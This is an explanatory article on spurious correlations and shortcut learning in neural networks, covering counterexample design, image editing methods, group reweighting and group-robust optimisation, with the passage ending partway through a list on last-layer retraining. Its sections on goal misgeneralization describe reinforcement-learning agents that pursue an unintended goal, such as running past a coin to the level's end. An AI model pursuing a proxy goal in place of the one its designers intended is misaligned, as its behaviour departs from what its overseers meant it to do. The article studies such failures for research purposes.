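# Designing training data to remove spurious correlations, and the difficulty of covering every edge case

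## What a spurious correlation is and why a network relies on it

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the input and the correct answer that holds in the training data but not in all the conditions where the system must work. Neural networks learn such links easily because training favours any pattern that lowers the error on the training examples. A network that depends on one can pass every routine test and then fail in use. One way to prevent this is to add, drop, reweight or edit training examples until the misleading feature no longer predicts the answer. To do this, developers need to know which feature misleads and have examples of the situations in which it does, both of which are harder to get than they sound.

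### A stop-sign classifier

Suppose a team wants a network that detects whether a street photograph contains a stop sign. The team collects 1,000 photographs in the United States. Half of them show a stop sign, which is always a red octagon with the word STOP on it. The other half show trees, parked cars and speed limit signs, with nothing red or eight-sided.

A *feature* is any property of the input that a decision could depend on, such as redness or having eight sides. The *label* is the answer the team attaches to each image, here "stop sign" or "not a stop sign". The *intended feature* is the property the designers want the decision to depend on, here the presence of a traffic sign that orders drivers to halt. Many other rules also get all 1,000 images right, including "anything red", "anything with eight sides" and "anything with the letters STOP on it". More photographs of the same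 kind would not help to choose between these rules.

The rules fail in other settings. Japan's stop sign is a red triangle pointing down, so the eight-sides rule misses it. American stop signs had a yellow face from 1924 to 1954, so the redness rule misses them in old photographs. Many signs in Quebec read ARRÊT, so a rule based on the word STOP misses those. Any rule that only checks for a red octagon will also mistake one on a T-shirt for a stop sign.

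*Standard training*, also called empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the network's weights to make the average error on the training set as small as possible. Every rule above has zero error, so minimising error does not favour the intended one. The team then usually runs an *in-distribution* test on images from the same source as the training data, typically a random portion held back from training. All the rules pass this test too. Only an *out-of-distribution* test, on images from a different source such as Japanese streets, can distinguish them. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that uses a spurious correlation, scores well on ordinary tests and fails when the correlation breaks.

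Real collections are seldom this clean. A more lifelike version of the same 1,000 photographs might look like this, with "contains a red octagon" as the cue:

| | Label: stop sign | Label: not a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Red octagon in the image** | 490 images (shortcut right) | 10 images (shortcut wrong) |
| **No red octagon in the image** | 10 images (shortcut wrong) | 490 images (shortcut right) |

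Each cell is a *group*, which contains all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. The 20 images in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer are *counterexamples*. The rule "red octagon means stop sign" gets 980 of the 1,000 images right (98%), but its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is zero.

A survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, sets the two ways of scoring side by side. In simplified notation, with *p* for a group's share of the data and *L* for the average loss within it:

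$$L_{\text{average}} = \sum_g p_g L_g \qquad\qquad L_{\text{worst group}} = \max_g L_g$$

Standard training minimises the left-hand quantity. If the loss simply counts mistakes, total failure in both small groups adds only 0.01 + 0.01, or two percentage points, so replacing the shortcut with the intended rule can reduce the loss by no more than that. In the clean version of the collection, the two small groups are empty, so the switch doesn't reduce the loss at all, and there are no examples from which to compute a worst-group accuracy that would reveal the problem.

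### Spurious with respect to what?

Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task, so the photographs alone don't show that redness is the wrong feature. If the team had wanted a detector of red objects, redness would be the intended feature and the lettering would be a distraction. Researchers disagree about how to define "spurious" precisely.

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, meaning that it arises by chance or because a third variable drives both sides. Machine-learning researchers mostly do not use the term this way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found a causal definition in 12 (4%). They also give an example of why the causal test fits prediction badly. The phase of the moon governs both the tides and the brightness of the night, so moonlight and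 tides are correlated although moonlight does not cause tides. Someone could still predict tides from moonlight fairly well, and could continue to do so.

The most common criterion in Bell and Wang's sample, used in 126 papers, was that a correlation is spurious if it fails to generalise beyond the training data. Relevance to the task was used in 104 papers, social harm in 80, and whether a human would use the same cue in 53 (a paper could count more than once). The generalisation test is incomplete because, as Bell and Wang point out, authors rarely say which data the correlation should generalise to. No correlation holds under every change of data, so requiring unlimited generalisation would make all of them spurious. The red-octagon rule generalises reasonably well from Ohio to Oregon but badly to Osaka, so whether it is spurious depends on where the car will drive.

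*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes the field as still lacking a unified formal definition, which seems fair. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proposes one that splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part must carry information about the label that the core part lacks during training, and must carry no such information during deployment. This definition suits tasks where the core part is only a noisy guide to the label, but it excludes cases like a network that uses redness to recognize stop signs. Knowing that an image contains a stop sign settles the label, so redness adds no information in training or deployment, yet a network may still use it.

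A third definition counts a correlation as spurious if it is an artefact of how people gathered the data. Ye and colleagues trace most spurious correlations to how the data were selected, through too few examples, over-represented groups or sampling noise. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied an especially pure case, the traces that cameras and image compression leave in the pixels. They assigned one of 22 JPEG compression settings to each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They then recompressed a share of the images with their class's setting and the rest with a random one, trained a network on the result, and repeated this for larger and larger shares. When the link between class and compression was strong, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images with the same artificial link. Someone who looked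 only at this second, in-distribution test would have thought the network was improving.

Naturally occurring links are far weaker. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), Stojnić and colleagues measured 0.047 between JPEG settings and class in ImageNet, and 0.067 in a larger version of it. Networks trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to such traces, although small differences in training recipe make that comparison less certain. The origin test can also be ambiguous. In a collection of captioned web images, the same researchers found that photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. This can be called an artefact of data collection, but it is also a fairly stable fact about how people photograph football.

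The practical approach for someone building a system is to list the conditions in which it will be used and call a correlation spurious if it fails in any of them, though listing the conditions is the hard part.

### Stars, moons and the yellow line

A small experiment shows what a network does when more than one rule fits its training data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network could classify these images in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. It did very well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between position and category,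 its performance dropped to random guessing, because it had learned to use position.

Position was easier for this network to learn than shape because the network was fully connected, meaning that each pixel had its own weight. If the pixels in two opposite quarters of the image have positive weights and the rest have negative ones, the sign of the weighted sum separates stars from moons. Recognising a star's outline wherever it appears takes a much more complex computation. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same small filters at every position. How easy a feature is to learn therefore depends on the architecture as well as the data. They also concede that the intended rule depends on the observer. People expect the network to use shape because they sort objects by shape themselves, but nothing in the training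 images conveyed that expectation.

The second experiment concerns agents that learn by trial and error from a reward. In 2022, Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It reliably went to the gem, as if it had learned "yellow" where the designers might have meant "line". In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated whether colour was the reason. They found that the original set-up shrank the images so much that lines vanished from the agent's view about half the time, and gems about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects in pure colours and reduced the maze to five squares by five. A training run then took 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents.

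The first 100 agents differed only in the random seed, which set each network's starting weights and the sequence of training mazes. Most went for the yellow gem over the red line, as before. Several showed no preference, though they navigated just as well. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went for the line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that those agents, which seemed to have learned shape, were instead relying on a single colour channel. An image reaches the agent as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through either the red or the green grid, and which one it comes to use is arbitrary. Agents that relied on green would go to the green line, and agents that relied on red would go to the gem. To check this, the researchers trained 100 new agents against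 a black background and offered each a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly. An agent's choice in that test also predicted its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, with an R² of 0.56. That is a decent fit, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained, and the researchers say they had expected a closer one.

The agents usually followed colour rather than shape, but more precisely they followed a colour channel, a feature no designer would have thought to list. Agents trained on the same data with the same procedure also learned different rules depending on the random seed. In a further batch of 512 agents, only one both navigated competently and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The authors warn that their maze may be too plain for agents to form a real concept of shape, and that objects in real photographs seldom have such pure colours. The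 variation between seeds is harder to dismiss, because a developer who trains a large model once has no second run to compare it with.

### Why the easy feature tends to win

Which pattern a network learns depends partly on chance and partly on *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks to favour simpler patterns over more complex ones, even when both predict the label equally well. In the stop-sign case, a patch of red is a much simpler pattern than a traffic sign that means drivers must stop.

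LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a version of this for a small two-layer network. Each input is a long row of plus and minus ones. The label depends on whether the first two entries agree, so neither entry predicts the label by itself. The third entry does match the label by itself in nearly every example, which makes it the simple, spurious feature. The few examples where it doesn't match form the minority.

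The network learns to use the third entry first, and exponentially fast. It soon classifies the majority examples with a wide margin, which slows further learning, and the rule about the first two entries stays suppressed. As the rows get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and zero on the minority. This happens with roughly the amount of data that would be enough to learn the intended rule if the third entry were uninformative.

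The proof requires an extreme correlation, in which the minority share shrinks towards zero as the rows get longer. When the minority share is fixed, preliminary evidence suggests a milder outcome, where the network eventually learns the intended rule but also keeps the spurious feature. It is still unclear how far either result carries over to large networks and natural images.

### The tank story

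Popular accounts usually illustrate spurious correlations with a poorly documented and probably false story about an army that trained a network to spot tanks in photographs. The network seemed flawless until someone noticed that the tank pictures came from cloudy days and the empty landscapes from sunny ones, so it had learned to recognize the weather. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online inquiry, collects versions in print from 1992 onwards and finds no primary source for any of them. In some versions the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty woods under clouds, and the dates range from the 1960s to the Gulf War.

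The most likely origin of the tank story is a question from the audience at a talk. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk on tank recognition about fifty years earlier and suggesting afterward that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right, and the project that best matches his memory had looked at image processing that removes overall brightness.

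The inquiry also argues that the legend exaggerates the danger, partly because developers now routinely vary the colour and brightness of training images at random. This argument has some support, since Stojnić and colleagues found that a combination of colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey greatly reduced a network's sensitivity to camera and compression traces. But researchers have documented real shortcuts. In 2018 Zech and colleagues examined a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. It had learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, which revealed the hospital and therefore the local rate of pneumonia. Geirhos and colleagues report that the network performed surprisingly poorly on scans from hospitals it had not seen.

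## Adding counterexamples, such as red octagons that are not stop signs

The most direct way to discourage a shortcut is to add counterexamples. For the stop-sign detector, these are photographs of red octagons labelled "not a stop sign". A short calculation shows how much these images help and why they can't make the red octagon useless as a cue.

### What 990 extra octagons change

In a hypothetical example, a team has 10,000 street photographs, and 1,000 of them show a stop sign, which is always a red octagon. Ten of the other 9,000 also contain a red octagon, for instance on a T-shirt or a shop front. The team then adds 990 more photographs of red octagons that are not stop signs.

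| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs (all red octagons) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Other images with a red octagon | 10 | 1,000 |
| Other images without one | 8,990 | 8,990 |
| Chance of a stop sign, given a red octagon | 99% | 50% |
| Chance of a stop sign, given no red octagon | 0% | 0% |
| Chance of a stop sign in any image (the base rate) | 10% | 9.1% |
| Accuracy of the rule "red octagon means stop sign" | 99.9% | 90.9% |

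Before the counterexamples are added, the rule that a red octagon is a stop sign misclassifies ten of 10,000 images. Afterwards it misclassifies 1,000, and its accuracy of 90.9% is no better than that of answering "not a stop sign" for every image. The larger error now pushes standard training toward a different rule.

The cue still predicts the label, though. Of the images with a red octagon, 50% show a stop sign, compared with 9.1% of all images. None of the images without a red octagon show one, because every stop sign in the collection is a red octagon. Before the counterexamples were added, knowing whether an image contained a red octagon removed 98% of the uncertainty about its label, measured in bits. It still removes 59%.

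Adding more red octagons that are not stop signs would not remove the correlation. Another 98,000 such images would lower the chance that a red octagon is a stop sign to 1%, but the chance of a stop sign without a red octagon would still be zero. The two chances can be equal only if some stop signs are not red octagons. To make them equal in the current collection, without the extra 98,000 images, the team would need 8,990 images of them, one for every ordinary image without an octagon, but such signs hardly exist in the United States.

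Colour and shape are partly legitimate cues, because traffic authorities made stop signs look alike so that drivers would recognise them. A detector that ignored colour and shape would discard good evidence. Counterexamples can teach a detector that a red octagon is not enough by itself to identify a stop sign.

### Counterexamples bring cues of their own

Once half of the red octagons are not stop signs, the network can use any difference between the two halves to tell them apart. Suppose the team took all 990 new photographs indoors, of mugs, toys and T-shirts. The rule "red octagon outdoors means stop sign" is then wrong only on the ten original street scenes, so it scores 99.9%, the same as the old shortcut. The same could happen if the new images all came from one phone or were all close-ups. To avoid this, the team would have to photograph its counterexamples on the same streets, with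 the same cameras and from the same distances as the stop signs.

A car whose detector had learned the outdoor rule would still stop for a red octagon on a billboard, and at least one car has done something like that. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* describes a Tesla Model 3 that kept braking in the middle of a road while its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was on. A billboard beside the road showed a stop sign and reminded drivers to stop for school buses.

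In 2020 a Tesla owner posted a video of a car that mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and began to stop, as reported in Business Insider's *Tesla's Autopilot confused a Burger King sign for a stop sign* (2020). The signs are circular, according to HotHardware's *Burger King Hilariously Capitalizes On Tesla's Autopilot Confusing Restaurant Logo*, so even a large set of octagonal counterexamples would not have included anything like them.

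These reports rely on owners' videos and, for Burger King, on the company's own campaign, which is why The Next Web's *Burger King is exposing a Tesla Autopilot bug* (2020) hedged its account. Tesla was also still testing the stop-sign feature at the time. The mistakes look real, but none of the reports shows which property of the signs the system responded to.

### Adding and removing objects

The stop sign is an awkward case because the cue and the object are the same thing. When they are separate, an editor can produce images with both, either one alone, or neither. In COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with objects outlined by hand, nearly every tennis racket appears with a person. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, found that a network trained on COCO detected 86.6% of rackets in images with people but only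 41.2% in images without. When they hid the people in images with both, the network's answer about the racket changed 63% of the time.

Their method, SPIRE, edits images until the cue stops predicting the label. They call the object to detect "Main" and the misleading one "Spurious", and state the target as:

$$P(\text{Main} \mid \text{Spurious}) = P(\text{Main} \mid \text{not Spurious})$$

A racket should be equally likely whether or not the image contains a person. The stop-sign collection could not meet this condition.

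To reach it, SPIRE copies images that contain both objects and removes one of them, or copies images that contain neither and adds one. The originals stay in the training set. The table compares SPIRE with an older method, which removes one object or the other at random, on a set of 200 images with a strong correlation. The percentages are calculated from the counts.

| | Original | Random removal | SPIRE |
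|---|---|---|---|
| Both objects | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Main only | 10 | 55 | 90 |
| Spurious only | 10 | 55 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 110 | 90 |
| Chance of Main, given Spurious | 90% | 62% | 50% |
| Chance of Main, given no Spurious | 10% | 33% | 50% |

Random removal weakens the correlation but leaves much of it, because it doesn't adjust for how many images of each kind the collection already has.

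In real collections most objects are rare. Only 3% of COCO images contain a tennis racket, and full balance would require huge numbers of edited images. For such cases SPIRE settles for the equality above. When the correlation is positive, it adds the same number of images, δ, to "Main only" and to "Spurious only", and chooses δ to satisfy:

$$\frac{\text{Both}}{\text{Both} + \text{Spurious only} + \delta} = \frac{\text{Main only} + \delta}{\text{Main only} + \text{Neither} + \delta}$$

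Before the team adds any examples, δ is about 2,993 for the hypothetical stop-sign collection. The team could make 2,993 red octagons that are not stop signs, but it could not edit away a stop sign's shape and colour and still have a stop sign.

SPIRE adds equal numbers of the two kinds to avoid the problem with the indoor photographs. It removes an object by covering it, for instance with a grey box. If it covered people only in images with rackets, every grey box would appear with a racket, and the network could learn to predict rackets from the boxes. With equal numbers, only half of the boxes appear with a racket. This precaution isn't always possible. If the original correlation is negative, as with ties and cats, SPIRE has to add objects to some images and remove them from others, and in the balanced version of the task the type of edit is then enough to predict the label.

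Plumb and colleagues tested the method at several scales, each time retraining at least the last layer of a network that had already learned the shortcut. In the full COCO dataset, they examined about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 where removing the second object changed the network's answer about the first at least 40% of the time. Retraining on the edited images raised average precision, a detection score out of 100, from 46.2 to 47.3 on balanced test data but lowered it from 64.1 to 63.7 on the ordinary test data. The performance gap between images with and without the spurious object shrank by 14% where the main object was present and by 28% where it was absent. These gains are small for a fairly elaborate procedure, although the network also improved from 38.9 to 41.3 on UnRel, a separate collection of images showing objects in odd places.

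A narrower task gave a much larger gain. The network had to distinguish runways from streets, and it relied on aeroplanes to do so. Retraining raised the balanced score from 48.9 to 83.2 and lowered the score on ordinary data by about two points. Removing an object can't turn a runway into a street, so the researchers removed the aeroplanes from every image that had them and added aeroplanes to every image that didn't. The grey boxes therefore stayed correlated with runways, but the method still worked. The test images were all unedited, so the network can't have achieved its score by detecting boxes.

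Counting how often objects appear together in the training set can fail to show which counterexamples are needed. People appear in 54% of the images with toothbrushes and in 54% of all images, so the two are uncorrelated, yet the network relied on the presence of people to detect toothbrushes. In a controlled version of the experiment, 5 of 13 pairs of objects showed little sign of a shortcut even when the correlation was nearly perfect. Someone who chose counterexamples from these counts would have added images for those five pairs and none for toothbrushes.

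### How many are enough?

In the calculation above, making the shortcut useless as a rule took 990 counterexamples, but networks sometimes abandon a shortcut with far fewer. The best-known evidence comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which is also the source of the yellow line and yellow gem example.

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, against a wall, then tested them on levels where it was in a random reachable place. The agents still ran and jumped competently, but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

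The researchers then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. Doing this in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 of the standard 100,000, greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin, and larger shares helped more. The paper gives the failure rates only in a chart, which also shows how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would run past it. Even agents trained without any randomly placed coins missed the coin somewhat less often than that, so they had not ignored it entirely.

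Moving the coin at random also means the designer doesn't need to know exactly what the shortcut is. The agents might have learned "go right" or "go to the wall", for example, and a coin in the middle of a level contradicts both rules. To find out which rule the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 trials. By contrast, the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall.

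The 2% figure does not hold in general. In a maze game from the same study, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner during training, and it learned to go to the corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged that region, the agent kept using location until the region was quite large. This may be because an agent that heads for the corner loses little reward when the cheese is two squares away, whereas an agent that runs past a coin near the start of a level loses its whole reward. If so, the effect of counterexamples depends on how badly the shortcut fails on each one as well as on how many there are.

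Image classifiers can also keep relying on a shortcut when more than 2% of their training images are counterexamples. Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In its training images, 95% of waterbirds are over water and 95% of landbirds are over land, so 5% of the images are counterexamples. In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) trained a network on these images in the ordinary way. It correctly classified 98.4% of test birds on their usual background, but only 76.1% on the other one.

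### Counterexamples to texture

Adding a few images won't help when the cue runs through an entire collection, as texture does in ImageNet. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested people and networks on images that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, shape accounted for 95.9% of people's answers and 22.1% of those from ResNet-50, a widely used image network.

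The researchers then replaced the texture of every image in ImageNet with the style of a painting, chosen at random from a set of 79,434, while keeping the outlines and the label. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, an elephant might have the surface of a watercolour or a mosaic, so texture is almost useless for predicting the class. A ResNet-50 trained on it classified images by shape 81% of the time.

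Geirhos and colleagues also checked that the new images had lost the texture cue. They used a modified network limited to patches of nine by nine pixels, which are too small to show an object's shape. Texture alone was enough for this network to include the right class in its five best guesses 70% of the time on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10% of the time on Stylized-ImageNet. This is a good test for any data design because it measures how accurate a model can still be on the altered data using only the shortcut.

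A ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images classified 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.1% after the usual training. Training on both collections raised accuracy to 74.6%, and further training on ordinary images alone raised it to 76.7%, slightly above the usual result. Training on both also made the network more robust to 13 of 15 common kinds of image damage, including noise, fog and snow, although none of these appeared in training. The network trained only on stylised images was not more robust to blur, possibly because paintings have many sharp edges. These results do not show whether such training also weakens shortcuts other than texture.

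The effect does not necessarily last. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that the network trained on stylised images went back to texture in 79.7% of cases after further training on ordinary ImageNet. The most accurate network of Geirhos and colleagues had gone through the same kind of final round, so its higher accuracy may owe little to shape. Counterexamples that appear only early in training may have no lasting effect on what the network relies on.

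### Generated counterexamples

Photographing a thousand red octagons that are not stop signs is slow, and some counterexamples are nearly impossible to find. For text, people can create counterexamples by editing a sentence until its label changes. For images, researchers increasingly use software to generate the missing examples, and the results depend heavily on how realistic the generated images are.

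Chang and colleagues tried two kinds of edit. In one, they cut out the object, filled the hole, and trained the network to predict that the object's class was absent. In the other, they kept the object and its label and scrambled the background. On Waterbirds, filling the hole with a natural-looking background from a generative network raised accuracy on birds with the unusual background from 76.1% to 85.6%. Filling it with shuffled pixels lowered accuracy to 71.7%, and random noise lowered it to 73.2%. They also removed a rectangle instead of the exact silhouette, because a bird-shaped hole would still have indicated a bird.

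Their best combination, which also penalised the network for being sensitive to background pixels, reached 90.6%, but accuracy on birds with the usual background fell from 98.4% to 94.8%. The edits are also crude, because they weaken the link between water and waterbirds by using false labels. The Waterbirds dataset has only two classes, so labelling an empty lake "not a waterbird" trains the network to call it a landbird.

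Artificially pasted backgrounds are also an easy case. On wildlife camera photographs from new locations, a realistic fill made no difference (70.1 against 70.2 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect), and the best combination of methods reached 74.0. Tiling the hole with a piece of background helped on Waterbirds but did worse than no edits on ImageNet-9, a collection with swapped backgrounds. The researchers recommend trying all the fills to see what works.

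In these methods the designer decides in advance what to change. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, let the trained network's own mistakes determine the edits. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. An image generator alters a training image until the network changes its answer.
2. A "teacher", either a person or another model, checks whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
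3. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training set with its original label.
4. The network trains again on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats.

A network that detects blond hair may have learned to associate it with women. In that case, the generator may change the network's answer by making a blond woman look like a man. The hair is still blond, so the teacher keeps the label "blond". The training set gains a blond man, the group it lacked, without anyone having to know beforehand that gender was the shortcut.

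Bender and colleagues compared the method with five others on five tasks. For the first four, they used 1,000 images with a strong artificial correlation. The scores are the average of the accuracies on the four groups, in percent:

| Task (and misleading feature) | Ordinary training | Best rival method | Generated counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
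| Smiling (copyright tag) | 51.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer cells (hospital) | 55.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Stage of ovarian follicles (size) | 65.9 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

The method also worked when the correlation was perfect and the training set contained no counterexamples for reweighting to use. But most of these results depend on an unusually good teacher, a second network trained on data without the artificial correlation. A developer who had such data would hardly need the method. A human teacher also produced a clear improvement, but that test used the simple squares and a weaker correlation. When the teacher answered at random, the network's performance fell to chance level, so the benefit came from correct labels rather than extra images. The choice of generator also mattered, since on the cancer task three alternatives either failed to improve the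 network or made it worse.

In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) picked a target label at random for each image, then changed the image until a trained network gave that label. The changes had to be small, affect few pixels and keep the image plausible for the target class. They then trained a second network on the altered images with the target labels, many of which a person would call wrong. Because the targets were random, only the added changes predicted the label, not the original bird or its background.

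On ordinary Waterbirds images, this second network had a worst-group accuracy of 76.1%, against 65.0% for standard training, while its overall accuracy was about one point lower. On a second dataset, of big and small dogs, Sadiku and colleagues claim an advantage over other kinds of altered image but not over standard training. It is unclear why the method works. The first network relied partly on backgrounds, so the changes that fool it would presumably include traces of background too. The authors leave a theoretical explanation to future work.

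All these methods rely on an image generator that itself learned from photographs and may have picked up the same correlations. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that generators steered by text often reproduce biases in their training data, so even a minor edit can change features that should have stayed the same. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of fast editing methods that change a person's gender along with their hair colour. Its own method separates an image into components and changes one at a time. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar separation to produce training data. A team that asks an ordinary generator for red octagons in the street could easily get images of octagons on metal posts at junctions, because that is where most red octagons are.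 If those images were labelled "not a stop sign", they would teach the detector to miss real stop signs.

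## Balancing groups, and why a network can still keep the shortcut

Finding or generating new counterexamples is slow, but most collections already contain a few. A team can increase their influence by dropping common examples, giving rare ones extra weight, or changing the training objective. These methods often work well if the team knows which group each example belongs to. Even with these methods, a large network may classify every counterexample in the training set correctly and still use the shortcut on new images, a failure that is easy to miss.

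### Waterbirds in detail

Researchers usually test these methods on Waterbirds, the benchmark of pasted birds from the previous section. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (oceans or lakes) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest).

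The training set has 4,795 images, and its smallest group has 56. The other sizes in this table are estimates, based on 95% of each kind of bird having its usual background.

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbird** | about 3,500 (73%) | about 180 (4%) |
| **Waterbird** | 56 (1%) | about 1,060 (22%) |

*Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images. Both sets split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. With the training proportions, the validation set would hold only about 14 waterbirds on land, too few to measure accuracy on them reliably. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a real project would normally have a skewed validation set, which makes it harder to choose good training settings.

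A ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds in the standard way classified every training image correctly. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, weighted by each group's share of the training data, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%. Waterbirds on land make up just 1.2% of the training data, so errors on them barely lower the average.

### Subsampling, reweighting and group-robust optimisation

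*Subsampling* discards images at random until every group is as small as the smallest one. For Waterbirds this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images, less than 5% of the training set. Subsampling can still work very well. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tried it on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. A large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%. Their best network trained on all the data with reweighting reached 74.4%. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point in its title.

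*Reweighting* keeps all the images but multiplies each one's loss by the inverse of its group's share of the data. With *n* training images, *p* for the share of the group that image *i* belongs to, and ℓ for the loss on one image, training minimises:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{p_{g(i)}}\,\ell_i$$

On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a weight of about 86 and a landbird on land about 1.4, so each group contributes the same total weight. A common variant draws training images from the four groups equally often, which has the same effect on average.

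*Group-robust optimisation*, usually called group DRO, adjusts the weights during training instead of fixing them in advance. It aims to minimise the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Each group has a weight *q*, and the algorithm alternates between updating the network and updating the weights:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

Here *L* is a group's loss and η sets how quickly the weights change. Suppose the four weights start at 0.25, three groups have a loss of 0.1, and the fourth has a loss of 1.1. With η set to 1 to make the effect visible, one update raises the fourth group's weight to 0.48. Training then concentrates on that group until another one has a higher loss.

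Sagawa and colleagues compared standard training with the last two methods, tuning the settings for each. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" tend to appear in pairs labelled "contradiction". The table gives the worst group's accuracy in percent, with the average in brackets.

| | Standard training | Reweighting | Group-robust optimisation |
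|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (97.0) | 88.0 (95.1) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA, blond hair | 47.8 (94.9) | 83.3 (92.9) | 88.9 (92.9) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (82.8) | 64.8 (81.2) | 77.7 (81.4) |

Reweighting produced large gains on images but did slightly worse than standard training on MultiNLI. The MultiNLI result shows one limitation of fixed weights, which is that some groups are harder to fit than others, and a group's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to fit. Fixed weights can also miss the best compromise between examples. In a constructed case with two examples, the best compromise has a worst loss of 0.6, while any choice of fixed weights leads to a worst loss of 1.0.

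Average accuracy fell by between one and four points in every case. Some loss is expected, because a spurious correlation helps prediction as long as it holds. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for a regression model, where relying on the spurious feature can lower the error on in-distribution data.

The group labels don't have to be perfect. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, including eyeglasses and smiling. This gave 64 groups instead of four. Worst-group accuracy on the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender label and 37.8% for standard training with the same settings. But lipstick is a close stand-in for gender, and someone has to suspect that gender matters to think of using it.

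### Retraining only the last layer

The cheapest of these methods leaves most of the network alone. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the procedure, which Kirichenko and colleagues developed under the name deep feature reweighting:

1. Train a network in the standard way, shortcut included.
2. Assemble a small set with equally many examples from each group, preferably ones the network has not trained on.
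3. Freeze every layer except the last and retrain that layer on the balanced set.

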